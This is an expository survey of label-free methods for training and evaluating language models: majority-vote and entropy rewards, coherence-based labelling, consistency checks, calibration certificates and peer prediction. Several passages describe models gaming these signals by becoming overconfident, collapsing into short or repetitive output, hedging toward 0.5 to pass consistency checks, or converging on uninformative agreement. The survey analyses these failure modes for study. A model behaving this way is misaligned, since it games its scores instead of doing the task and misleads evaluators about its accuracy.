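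For longer answers, developers compute entropy over the next word or over the meaning of the whole answer. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and trains the model to reduce the entropy across the groups. It argues that a good model should avoid ambiguity and make decisive predictions, and cites earlier findings that low entropy is associated with high accuracy. A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-word distributions are from uniform.

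*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used low entropy as the only reward and improved scores on mathematics and science tests across several families of models. Some of the largest gains came from two mathematics models that started at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so part of what they gained was probably the ability to answer in the expected form. Models that already followed instructions well also improved.

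Majority voting gave the most striking results. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a test's questions without their answers. The model wrote 64 solutions to each question. The most common final answer became the label, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched and 0 if it didn't. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a hard high-school competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On MATH-500 it scored nearly as well as the same model trained on the test's true answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

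### How accuracy can rise when the labels are the model's own

Suppose a model assigns 60 percent probability to one answer and 40 percent to the other on each of a hundred yes-or-no questions, and is well calibrated, so the more probable answer is right on 60 of them. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent right on average. If training on majority votes makes it always give the more probable answer, it gets 60 percent right. Accuracy rises by eight percentage points, although the training added no information about the questions.

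The model's probabilities have become much worse. Its average Brier loss was 0.24 when it reported 0.6, and it is 0.40 now that it reports certainty, because it is completely wrong on 40 questions. Reporting 0.5 on every question would have given a loss of only 0.25. So the training has replaced hedging with worse forecasts, while the accuracy figure shows only an improvement.

He et al. calculate how fast this sharpening happens. In their model, each round of training, if run to completion, would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a term that keeps the model close to its previous version. With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. If the majority answer never changes, its probability converges to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

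They also trained a model with an entropy reward on each of 25 problems separately. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already favored. In the other 3, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong.

But sharpening can't explain all of the gains. After training, Zuo and colleagues' model did better with single answers than it had done with a majority vote before training. One reason is that a reward can be right even when the label is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and ten attempts give 3, 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 7. The vote picks 3, so the two attempts that gave 3 wrongly earn a reward and the one that gave 7 wrongly earns nothing, but the other seven correctly earn nothing. When training on AIME 2024 began, the votes were right on only 37 percent of problems, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct.

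A yes-or-no question offers no such protection, because if the vote is wrong, every "yes" and every "no" gets the wrong reward. The results on GPQA, whose questions have only four options, fit this. All six models in the main comparison gained less there than on any of the three mathematics tests. Science questions also differ from mathematics questions in other ways, so the number of options may not be the whole reason.

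*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a second explanation. A training step adds up the gradients from many questions and applies the sum to weights that all the questions share. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if many wrong labels push in the same direction.

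They tested this by computing updates from true labels and from corrupted ones on the same set of answers, then comparing their expected directions on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). When they flipped 20 percent of the rewards at random, the value stayed at about 1. When they instead flipped the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers, it fell to 0.29 at 20 percent and −0.13 at 31 percent. Majority votes also gave a value of about 1 on all five models tested.

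The effect also reached problems outside the training set. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. Most of the improvement was sharpening, though. On the full 500-problem test, training on votes raised single-answer accuracy by 24 points, close to the 26 points from training on true labels. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7 percent to only 77.2 percent with votes, compared with 84.5 percent with true labels.

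Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where errors are shared across questions, as with widely held misconceptions. Overconfidence is also a shared error. Under the Brier score, true labels would push 40 percent of well-calibrated 0.6 reports down and the rest up, and these pushes would cancel out. Majority votes push nearly all of the reports up, and adding more questions doesn't remove that bias.

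### Overconfidence and collapse

True labels don't guarantee good calibration either. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that rewarding only correct answers doesn't penalize guessing, and finds that ordinary reinforcement learning with such a reward makes calibration worse. Its remedy, like the training method in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, is to score the confidence the model states with its answer. This improved calibration and kept the answers accurate. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on seven tasks and found that imitating reference answers gave well-calibrated confidence, while two reward-based methods made the model overconfident.

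The repair in *Beyond Binary Rewards* requires labels for whether each answer was correct. If a majority vote supplied those labels, a model would score best by stating the probability that its answer agrees with the vote. Sharpening pushes that probability towards 1, so a model could get a perfect score while being certain of every answer, including the wrong ones.

Accuracy can eventually suffer as well. In experiments by He and colleagues, a small model trained with majority-vote rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems at first matched or beat a copy trained on true answers. Then the vote reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the test scores fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When the reward was instead the probability of the whole answer, models produced very short answers, since each extra word lowers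 that probability. When the reward was for low average entropy, they produced repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular false answer to a single question earns the reward, becomes more popular, and wins the next vote by a larger margin. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. Either the sample was too small to show the model's most common answer, or that answer is itself wrong. A larger sample fixes the first problem, but if the most common answer is wrong, it makes the vote return that answer more reliably.

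In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps caused no collapse, but training on 512 or more did. They then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were correct, yet accuracy on two other tests improved. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, so it can become sure of 32 wrong answers without losing its general ability to reason. Short runs on small sets are therefore a reasonable way to raise test scores, but they don't help anyone estimate how likely those 32 answers are to be right.

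### Labels that predict one another

A vote treats each question separately. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) look for labels that make sense together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives a set of true-or-false labels a score with two parts. The first, mutual predictability, measures how well the pretrained model can guess each label after seeing all the others, by adding up the log probabilities it gives to the labels. The second subtracts points for contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same arithmetic problem are both marked true.

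Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels, picks another example, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the other labels. It then repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and sometimes if it doesn't, which helps it recover from a bad start. Finally, the developer trains the model on the finished labels.

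| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal Coherence Maximization | Provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (benchmark) |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (benchmark) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |

The method nearly matched the benchmark labels on two tasks and beat ordinary human labels on the third. It also avoids one weakness of contrast-consistent search, whose loss stays the same if every answer is reversed. A pretrained model has already learned how the words "true" and "false" are used, so labels that mark lying as harmless and honesty as harmful are hard for it to predict.

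Giving every example the same label is a hedge-like way to do well on this score, because each label is then very easy to predict from the others. When Wen and colleagues removed the check for contradictions, the search almost always ended with uniform labels on the task of comparing replies. The check doesn't allow replies A and B to each be better than the other, so uniform labels lower the score.

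The information in the labels comes from pretraining. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used the method to pick the better poem in each pair. It did no better than guessing, because the model had not learned to associate mentions of the sun with better poems. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, proving that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. It also describes the whole procedure, including pretraining, as semi-supervised.

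Like the vote, the method loses information about probabilities because it labels each example true or false. An example with a probability of 0.6 gets the same label as one with 0.99.

### What happens on questions with no right answer

The tests described so far use questions with known answers, on which confidence is usually appropriate. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) mixes solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no factual answer and so don't warrant confidence. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the political claims.

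They measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the mathematics. If a method were equally confident about both kinds of statement, the share would be about half. The share stayed below 60 percent for every method that lacked labels for the task, even though some were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. These included contrast-consistent search and a method related to Internal Coherence Maximization that takes less compute. In the latter, a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. Probes trained on labels from a much easier task were overconfident too.

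As an upper limit for comparison, the researchers trained a probe on correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for the political claims. Setting those targets required someone to know before training which questions should get 0.5.

Other tests in the same study showed that the methods could produce confident labels that tracked something other than truth. When the task was to sort public statements by factual accuracy, most methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The accuracy of most methods also dropped by more than ten points when the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these datasets are artificial, and a model may easily separate sums from political opinions for reasons unrelated to truth. They worry more that people would use these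 methods where no labels exist to check them, so a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

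## What can logical consistency checks still detect?

Before the 2026 football World Cup, a model might have given Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so at least one of these numbers was wrong, and anyone could have known that before the first match. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes such examples into a test. The evaluator picks questions whose true answers must satisfy a known relation, asks the model each question separately, and looks for answers that violate the relation.

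"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" first tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who is winning. Yet in 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluations of the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

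Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts of events years away. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1, but they were off by more than 0.2 on 52.6 percent of questions for GPT-3.5 and 10.9 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on a harder check, which compares conditional probabilities using Bayes' rule, with strong violations on 58.8 percent of questions compared with 68.6 percent. Randomness in the models' answers explained little of this. Repeating a question word for word produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as paraphrasing it.

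### Why an incoherent forecast can always be improved

A set of probabilities is coherent if some single probability distribution could have produced them all. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to an event A and 0.4 to its opposite. The two add up to 1.2, so no distribution could have produced them. Lowering each by 0.1 makes them coherent and also improves their combined Brier score, whether or not A happens:

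| Forecast for A and for not-A | Total Brier loss if A happens | Total Brier loss if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Changing the reports from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.3) lowers the total Brier loss by 0.02 whichever outcome occurs. If we plot each pair of reports as a point and the possible outcomes as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the loss is the squared distance from the reports to the outcome that occurs. Coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between the two outcomes. The closest point on that line to (0.8, 0.4) is (0.7, 0.3), at a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The shortest path meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem, moving to the line reduces the squared distance to both outcomes by 0.02.

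Bruno de Finetti first studied this connection using the Brier score. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* extends the result to every continuous, strictly proper score. With more questions, the coherent forecasts fill a solid shape whose corners are the logically possible outcomes. The point in that shape nearest to an incoherent forecast scores better than that forecast whichever outcome occurs. Distance is measured by squared distance for the Brier score and by the score's own divergence for other scores.

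De Finetti's older argument for coherence was that incoherent probabilities commit a person to bets that lose money whatever happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, show that the two standards agree for a large class of strictly proper scores. Later work, such as *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), looks for the weakest conditions on a score that still give the result.

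The guarantee covers only the total loss, so the loss on a single question can rise. If A happens, the repair from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the loss on A from 0.04 to 0.09, while the loss on not-A falls from 0.16 to 0.09. The repair then doesn't help an evaluator who only cares about the first question. Other repairs would also work. Any probability for A between about 0.684 and 0.707, with the complementary probability for not-A, gives a lower total loss than the original pair whether or not A happens.

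### Why coherent forecasts cannot be ranked

By the second half of the same theorem, no coherent forecast scores at least as well as a different coherent forecast in every possible case. This limits what consistency checks can do about hedging.

The proof needs only strict propriety. Suppose f is a coherent forecast and g is a different forecast whose total loss is no higher than f's in every case. Because f is coherent, some probability distribution gives exactly the probabilities in f. Under that distribution, g's average loss can't be higher than f's, since g's loss is never higher. But f reports the true probabilities under this distribution and g doesn't, so a strictly proper score must give f the lower average loss, which is a contradiction.

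Ranking (0.7, 0.3) against (0.5, 0.5) requires the outcome. The first pair's total loss is 0.32 lower than the second's if A happens and 0.48 higher if it doesn't. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.7 expects the first pair to do better by 0.08, while someone who gives it 0.5 expects the second to do better by the same amount.

A forecaster who believes A has probability 0.7 can therefore hedge by reporting 0.5 for both A and not-A without failing any consistency check. Uneven hedging is easier to catch. If a model reports 0.9 for one wording of a question and 0.5 for another, the answers conflict, but the conflict alone doesn't show whether the 0.5 was a hedge or the 0.9 was overconfident.

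### Ten checks and two forecasters who know nothing

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into an automated test with ten checks. Two imaginary forecasters show how much knowledge it takes to pass. The first answers 0.5 to everything. The second treats every basic claim as an independent toss of a fair coin and derives its other answers from the rules of probability. It gives 0.5 to any basic claim, 0.25 to "P and Q", 0.75 to "P or Q", 0.125 to "P and Q and R", and 0.5 to any claim conditional on others.

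In the table's second column, each phrase stands for the probability the forecaster gives it, and "Q if P" means the probability of Q given that P happens.

| Check | What must hold | Always 0.5 | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | P + not-P = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, passes | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, passes |
| PARAPHRASE | P = P reworded | 0.5 = 0.5, passes | 0.5 = 0.5, passes |
| CONSEQUENCE | P ≤ Q, when P implies Q | 0.5 ≤ 0.5, passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.5, passes |
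| ANDOR | P + Q = (P or Q) + (P and Q) | 1 = 1, passes | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 + 0.25, passes |
| AND | (P and Q) is at least P + Q − 1 and 0, and at most P and Q | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5, passes | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5, passes |
| OR | (P or Q) is at least P and Q, and at most P + Q and 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1, passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1, passes |
| BUT | (P or Q) = P + (Q and not-P) | 0.5 against 1, fails | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25, passes |
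| COND | P × (Q if P) = (P and Q) | 0.25 against 0.5, fails | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, passes |
| CONDCOND | P × (Q if P) × (R if P and Q) = (P and Q and R) | 0.125 against 0.5, fails | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, passes |
| EXPEVIDENCE | P = (P if Q) × Q + (P if not-Q) × (1 − Q) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25, passes | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25, passes |

The constant forecaster passes seven of the ten checks and the fair-coin forecaster passes all ten, though neither uses any information about the world. To pass, the fair-coin forecaster only has to recognize how a question is built from simpler ones.

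In the CONSEQUENCE row, P implies Q, so the two claims can't be independent coin flips. An evaluator could expose a forecaster that treats them that way by adding an eleventh check, that "P and Q" is exactly as likely as P. A slightly more careful forecaster could pass that check too, by listing the combinations that logic allows (both true, only Q true, neither true) and giving each a probability of 1/3, so that P gets 1/3 and Q gets 2/3. No check of this kind can catch this forecaster, because its answers all come from one probability distribution.

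Paleka and colleagues note that forecasting 50 percent on every question would pass PARAPHRASE, EXPEVIDENCE and NEGATION, but they expect that passing many different checks is hard "without a consistent world model". However, the fair-coin forecaster does have a consistent world model, which gives every basic claim a probability of 50 percent.

### Do more consistent models forecast better?

To compare violations across checks, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecaster's answers as prices in a betting market. A trader who moves a price from q to r earns ln(r/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. The size of a violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For the pair 0.8 and 0.4, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 0.71 and 0.29, which earns about 0.049 either way. This profit is the gain from the dominance theorem, measured with the logarithmic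 score instead of the Brier score, which is why the repaired probability is now 0.71. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, roughly what a trader can make from answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a question and its opposite.

They tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. All the questions had since resolved, so they could also compute Brier scores. They left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, the loss from always answering 0.5, because including them would have made the result look stronger. A positive correlation here means that forecasters with larger violations also had worse Brier scores.

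| Check | Correlation on forecasting-site questions | Correlation on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| COND | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CONDCOND | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| AND | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| NEGATION | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| BUT | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| ANDOR | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| OR | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A constant forecast of 0.5 fails three of the checks, and two of those, COND and CONDCOND, are among the most informative. NEGATION, the simplest check, has the wrong sign on the news questions.

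Even on COND, two models of the time were about as inconsistent as a forecaster that always answers 0.5. Under the trading measure, that forecaster has a violation of about 0.069 on every COND check. On the news questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 0.07 and the smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 0.062.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with different models and questions. It compared 15 models on forecasts about stocks one day ahead. The rankings by trading profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. But profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and 32 in Brier score. Consistency checks are therefore sensitive to differences between models, but a large gain in consistency came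 with a small gain in accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues point out that part of the correlation exists because stronger models tend to be better at both logic and forecasting. General ability doesn't seem to explain all of it, since their forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, correlated less strongly with the Brier scores (0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions). A consistency score is reasonable evidence for an evaluator choosing among existing models to forecast questions that will resolve years from now. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028 for this purpose.

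### When consistency becomes the target

The correlation was measured on models that nobody had trained to pass these checks. Training on the checks could produce any forecaster that scores well on them, including the fair-coin forecaster, which would have no violations and a Brier loss of 0.25 on every basic claim. If a study included a few models like it, the correlation could disappear.

Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by instructing it to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but strong violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent on paraphrases and from 58.8 to 68.6 percent on Bayes' rule.

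Paleka and colleagues tried a more mechanical method, which they call ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, the system generates related questions, puts all of them to the model, and replaces the original answer with the price that the trader would move it to. It can also apply the same procedure to its own adjusted answers. They ran up to four rounds with GPT-4o mini. Three versions used one kind of check each, and a fourth combined NEGATION and PARAPHRASE. These are the average violations and Brier scores of the three single-check versions on the news questions:

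| | Original model | Four rounds of NEGATION | Four rounds of PARAPHRASE | Four rounds of EXPEVIDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION violation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| PARAPHRASE violation | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| BUT violation | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| COND violation | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| CONDCOND violation | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.044 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

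Fixing NEGATION nearly eliminated violations of that check, but it roughly doubled violations of BUT and COND and made the forecasts less accurate. The combined version also ended with a worse Brier score, 0.202. Fixing PARAPHRASE or EXPEVIDENCE alone improved the score slightly. Some of that improvement may come simply from combining answers to related questions, which often helps forecasts. Overall, Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable gain in accuracy or on the checks that a version didn't use.

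The worse Brier score doesn't contradict the dominance theorem. The theorem guarantees a lower combined loss on a question and its negation, but the last row scores only the original question. Presumably the model answered the negated questions worse than the originals, and the procedure carried those errors into the original answers.

ArbitrageForecaster adjusts answers without retraining the model. Training a model on consistency checks could add another problem, because the simplest checks can reward hedging directly. The earlier answers of 0.8 and 0.4 should total 1 but exceed it by 0.2. Moving each halfway to 0.5 gives 0.65 and 0.45, which reduces the error to 0.1. The same adjustment halves the gap between answers to two wordings of one question. A model can therefore reduce its violations either by making its answers agree or by moving them all towards 0.5, which requires no better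 understanding of the questions.

The trading measure strengthens this pull because it penalizes the same gap more heavily near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6, which total 1.1, produce a violation of about 0.010, while answers of 0.95 and 0.15, which have the same total, produce one of about 0.030. This design is reasonable because a ten-point disagreement matters more when one answer is close to certain. But a model whose answers vary a little with the wording can lower its penalty by becoming less confident.

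COND and CONDCOND keep the model from answering 0.5 to every question, since a constant 0.5 fails both checks, but the model can still approach the fair-coin forecaster. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy a consistency score without forecasting better, and suggest that an adversary could choose the checks during training. This makes it harder for the model to pass by exploiting gaps in a fixed list of checks, but an adversary can't find a violation in fully coherent answers.

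### What incoherence proves about calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this normally requires labels. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, asks how much miscalibration an evaluator can prove from only the model's answers and the logic of the questions. The method considers every logically possible set of labels and finds the one that gives the model the lowest calibration error. The model's true calibration error must be at least that large, and Kato calls this lower bound a certificate.

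Suppose a model classifies thousands of items, and on every item it answers 0.8 to "A?" and 0.4 to "not A?". If A is true for a share f of the items, the first answer is off by |0.8 − f| and the second by |0.4 − (1 − f)|. The average of the two errors is 0.1 when f is between 0.6 and 0.8 and larger otherwise, so the certificate, the smallest average error possible for any f, is 0.1.

A bettor could reach the same figure. By selling one ticket for 0.8 that pays 1 if A is true, and another for 0.4 that pays 1 if A is false, they would collect 1.2 and pay out exactly 1 whatever the label is. The guaranteed profit is 0.2, or 0.1 per ticket. Kato proves more generally that, when the model gives finitely many different answers, the smallest calibration error the labels could leave equals the largest average profit a bettor can guarantee, provided the stakes use only the information that the notion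 of calibration allows.

The example also shows why a violation cannot be attributed to one answer. If f is 0.8, the answer to "A?" is calibrated and the answer to "not A?" is off by 0.2. If f is 0.6, it is the other way round. Kato proves that the evaluator can never identify a particular open question (one whose answer is neither certain nor impossible) as miscalibrated, because some set of labels always makes that question calibrated and puts the error in the others. The evaluator can only conclude that at least one of the questions has an error as large as the certificate.

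A model's answers to a single open question can never be refuted, because the labels might have come from coins weighted to match its probabilities, and then every answer would be calibrated. This is true even if the model always answers 0.5 or answers at random. Coherent answers to several questions can't be refuted either. By definition, some distribution could have produced them, and if the labels came from that distribution, the model would be calibrated. A coherent model therefore always gets a certificate of zero, even if its answers have nothing to do with the truth, and Kato stresses that zero means "not refuted".

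Incoherence on individual items doesn't always prove miscalibration either. In one of Kato's examples, a model answers "A?" with 0 on half the items and 1 on the other half, and is right every time. It answers "not A?" with 0.5 throughout. The two answers never add up to 1, yet both are calibrated, because A is false half the time. The 0.5 is clearly a hedge, since the model could have subtracted its answer to "A?" from 1 and been right every time. A consistency check detects this hedging, which a calibration test would miss even with labels.

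Kato tested the method on four models that classify texts, using a public data set of news stories and another of encyclopedia entries. For each text, the models chose among the categories and answered separate yes-or-no questions about each category and its opposite. The encyclopedia questions also included combinations of categories. Kato registered the design before collecting the main data and designed the statistical analysis to keep the chance of any false certificate at or below 5 percent.

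| Model | Certificate on news topics | Certificate on encyclopedia categories |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (a commercial decision model) | 0.029 | not collected |
| Eikos-4B (a decision model with public weights) | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (the model Eikos builds on) | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (an older text classifier) | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates were positive. The highest, 0.194, means that the model's stated probabilities differed from the true frequencies by a weighted average of at least 19 percentage points across the questions. The eighth combination failed a small pilot test, so Kato collected no further data for it. The certificates first became positive after 170 to 1,580 texts. They were about half to nine tenths as large as the calibration errors Kato estimated using the real labels. The method can therefore detect much of the error without labels in models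 that nobody has made coherent.

Making the answers coherent removes this evidence but may not remove the error. Suppose exactly one of three options is true, and a model always gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, while their true frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The certificate is 0.1. The nearest coherent answers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which have a better total Brier score whichever option is true. The certificate falls to zero, but the average calibration error rises from about 0.167 to 0.2. Evaluators should therefore compute certificates on the model's original answers, before any repair or consistency training.

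Kato also shows that replacing all the answers with their average never raises the calibration error on a single question. If a model answers 0.25 on half the items and 0.75 on the other half, the average is 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated if the event happens half the time. A model can therefore hedge on every item and still be calibrated. If the original answers were accurate, the change raises the average Brier loss from 0.1875 to 0.25, but an evaluator needs labels to see the difference.

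## Can other forecasters stand in for the outcome?

A coherent forecaster's own answers can't show whether it is hedging, but a second forecaster's answers to the same questions may provide some evidence. Peer prediction scores forecasters by how their reports relate to other forecasters' reports, without observing the outcome.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each model is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When the first model's evidence points to "yes", it should believe "yes" with probability 0.8. It should also expect the second model to answer "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. When its evidence points to "no", that probability is 0.32. If an evaluator uses the second model's answer instead of the outcome to compute the Brier score, the first model's expected score again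 depends on what it believes.

The second model's answer is a noisy substitute for the outcome, so a model that believes 0.8 now gets its best expected score by reporting 0.68. Reporting 0.5 instead raises the expected penalty by (0.68 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.032, compared with 0.09 when the real outcome is available. An evaluator who knows how often the second model errs can correct for the errors, as surrogate scoring rules do.

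More seriously, the incentive depends on the second model's behavior. If that model answers "yes" to everything, the first does best by always reporting 1. Honesty is therefore only an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by deviating while the others are honest. Under a strictly proper score with real outcomes, honesty is best whatever the others do.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest form of peer prediction is output agreement, which rewards people when their answers match. In the ESP Game, two players see the same image, type words that describe it, and score when both type the same word. Waggoner and Chen report that the game has collected labels for more than a hundred million images.

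Matching works well for things nearly everyone can see. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the contrasting example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx. The other player probably won't, so the expert does better by typing just "lynx".

The expert may even have to give a wrong answer. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, the correct answer is A in the first of three possible situations (probability 0.40) and B in the second (0.35) and third (0.25). Player 1 always knows the answer. Player 2 can recognize only the third situation, and otherwise thinks A slightly more likely and honestly says "A". When the answer is B, player 1 therefore expects player 2 to say "A" with probability 0.58, and says "A" too. Player 2 then does best by always saying "A", so both players say "A" every time, even though B is more likely to be correct.

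When forecasters report probabilities, rewarding them for agreement encourages hedging. Suppose the two models are rewarded more when the squared distance between their reports is smaller. If the second reports its honest estimate of 0.8 or 0.2, the first should report the average it expects from the second, which is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608 when its own estimate is 0.8. The second should then respond by reporting 0.539 when its estimate is 0.8, and each further response brings the reports closer to 0.5. Waggoner and Chen prove that such a sequence always converges to the average implied by common knowledge, meaning what all players know, know that the others know, and so on. Here the only common knowledge is that the odds are even, so both models end up reporting 0.5.

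### Scoring predictions of other people's answers

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the method that gave peer prediction its name. Their method requires the evaluator to know how the forecasters' information is related. Each forecaster says only "yes" or "no", and the evaluator turns that answer into a forecast of what a peer will say. In the example, "yes" becomes a 0.68 probability that the peer says "yes", and "no" becomes 0.32. The evaluator then scores this forecast against the peer's actual answer.

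If its peer is honest, a model with evidence for "yes" expects a Brier loss of 0.218 for saying "yes" and 0.347 for saying "no", so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both models say "yes" to every question, each has a loss of only (1 − 0.68)² = 0.102 per question. Both then do better than if they were honest, and neither can reduce its loss by changing its answers alone.

Lehmann notes that in most real applications, evaluators are unlikely to know forecasters' prior beliefs or how forecasters update them. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, proposed in 2004, participants supply the missing information. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so it rewards answers that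 are more common than people expected.

Suppose a large crowd of forecasters like the two models answers a question whose true answer is "yes". About 80 percent say "yes" and predict that 68 percent of the crowd will agree. The others predict that 32 percent will say "yes", so the geometric mean of the predictions is about 58 percent. "Yes" scores 0.313 because it is more common than predicted, and "no" scores −0.621 because it is less common than predicted. If the true answer is "no", the two scores are reversed. Someone who believes "yes" with probability 0.8 therefore expects 0.126 for saying "yes" and −0.434 for saying "no". In a large, honest crowd, the share giving each answer reveals the true one, so the score works almost as if the outcome were known.

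The method needs many participants to produce reliable shares. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) note in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that Prelec's analysis assumes an infinitely large crowd. They also note that it proves only that the honest equilibrium has a payoff at least as high as any other, so others may tie with it. Later versions of the method work with small groups.

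### Why uninformative equilibria always exist

In an uninformative equilibrium, everyone ignores what they know about the question when they report, and nobody gains by being the first to change. These equilibria arise because knowing something about the question doesn't help anyone predict answers that have nothing to do with it, so nobody earns more by using that knowledge.

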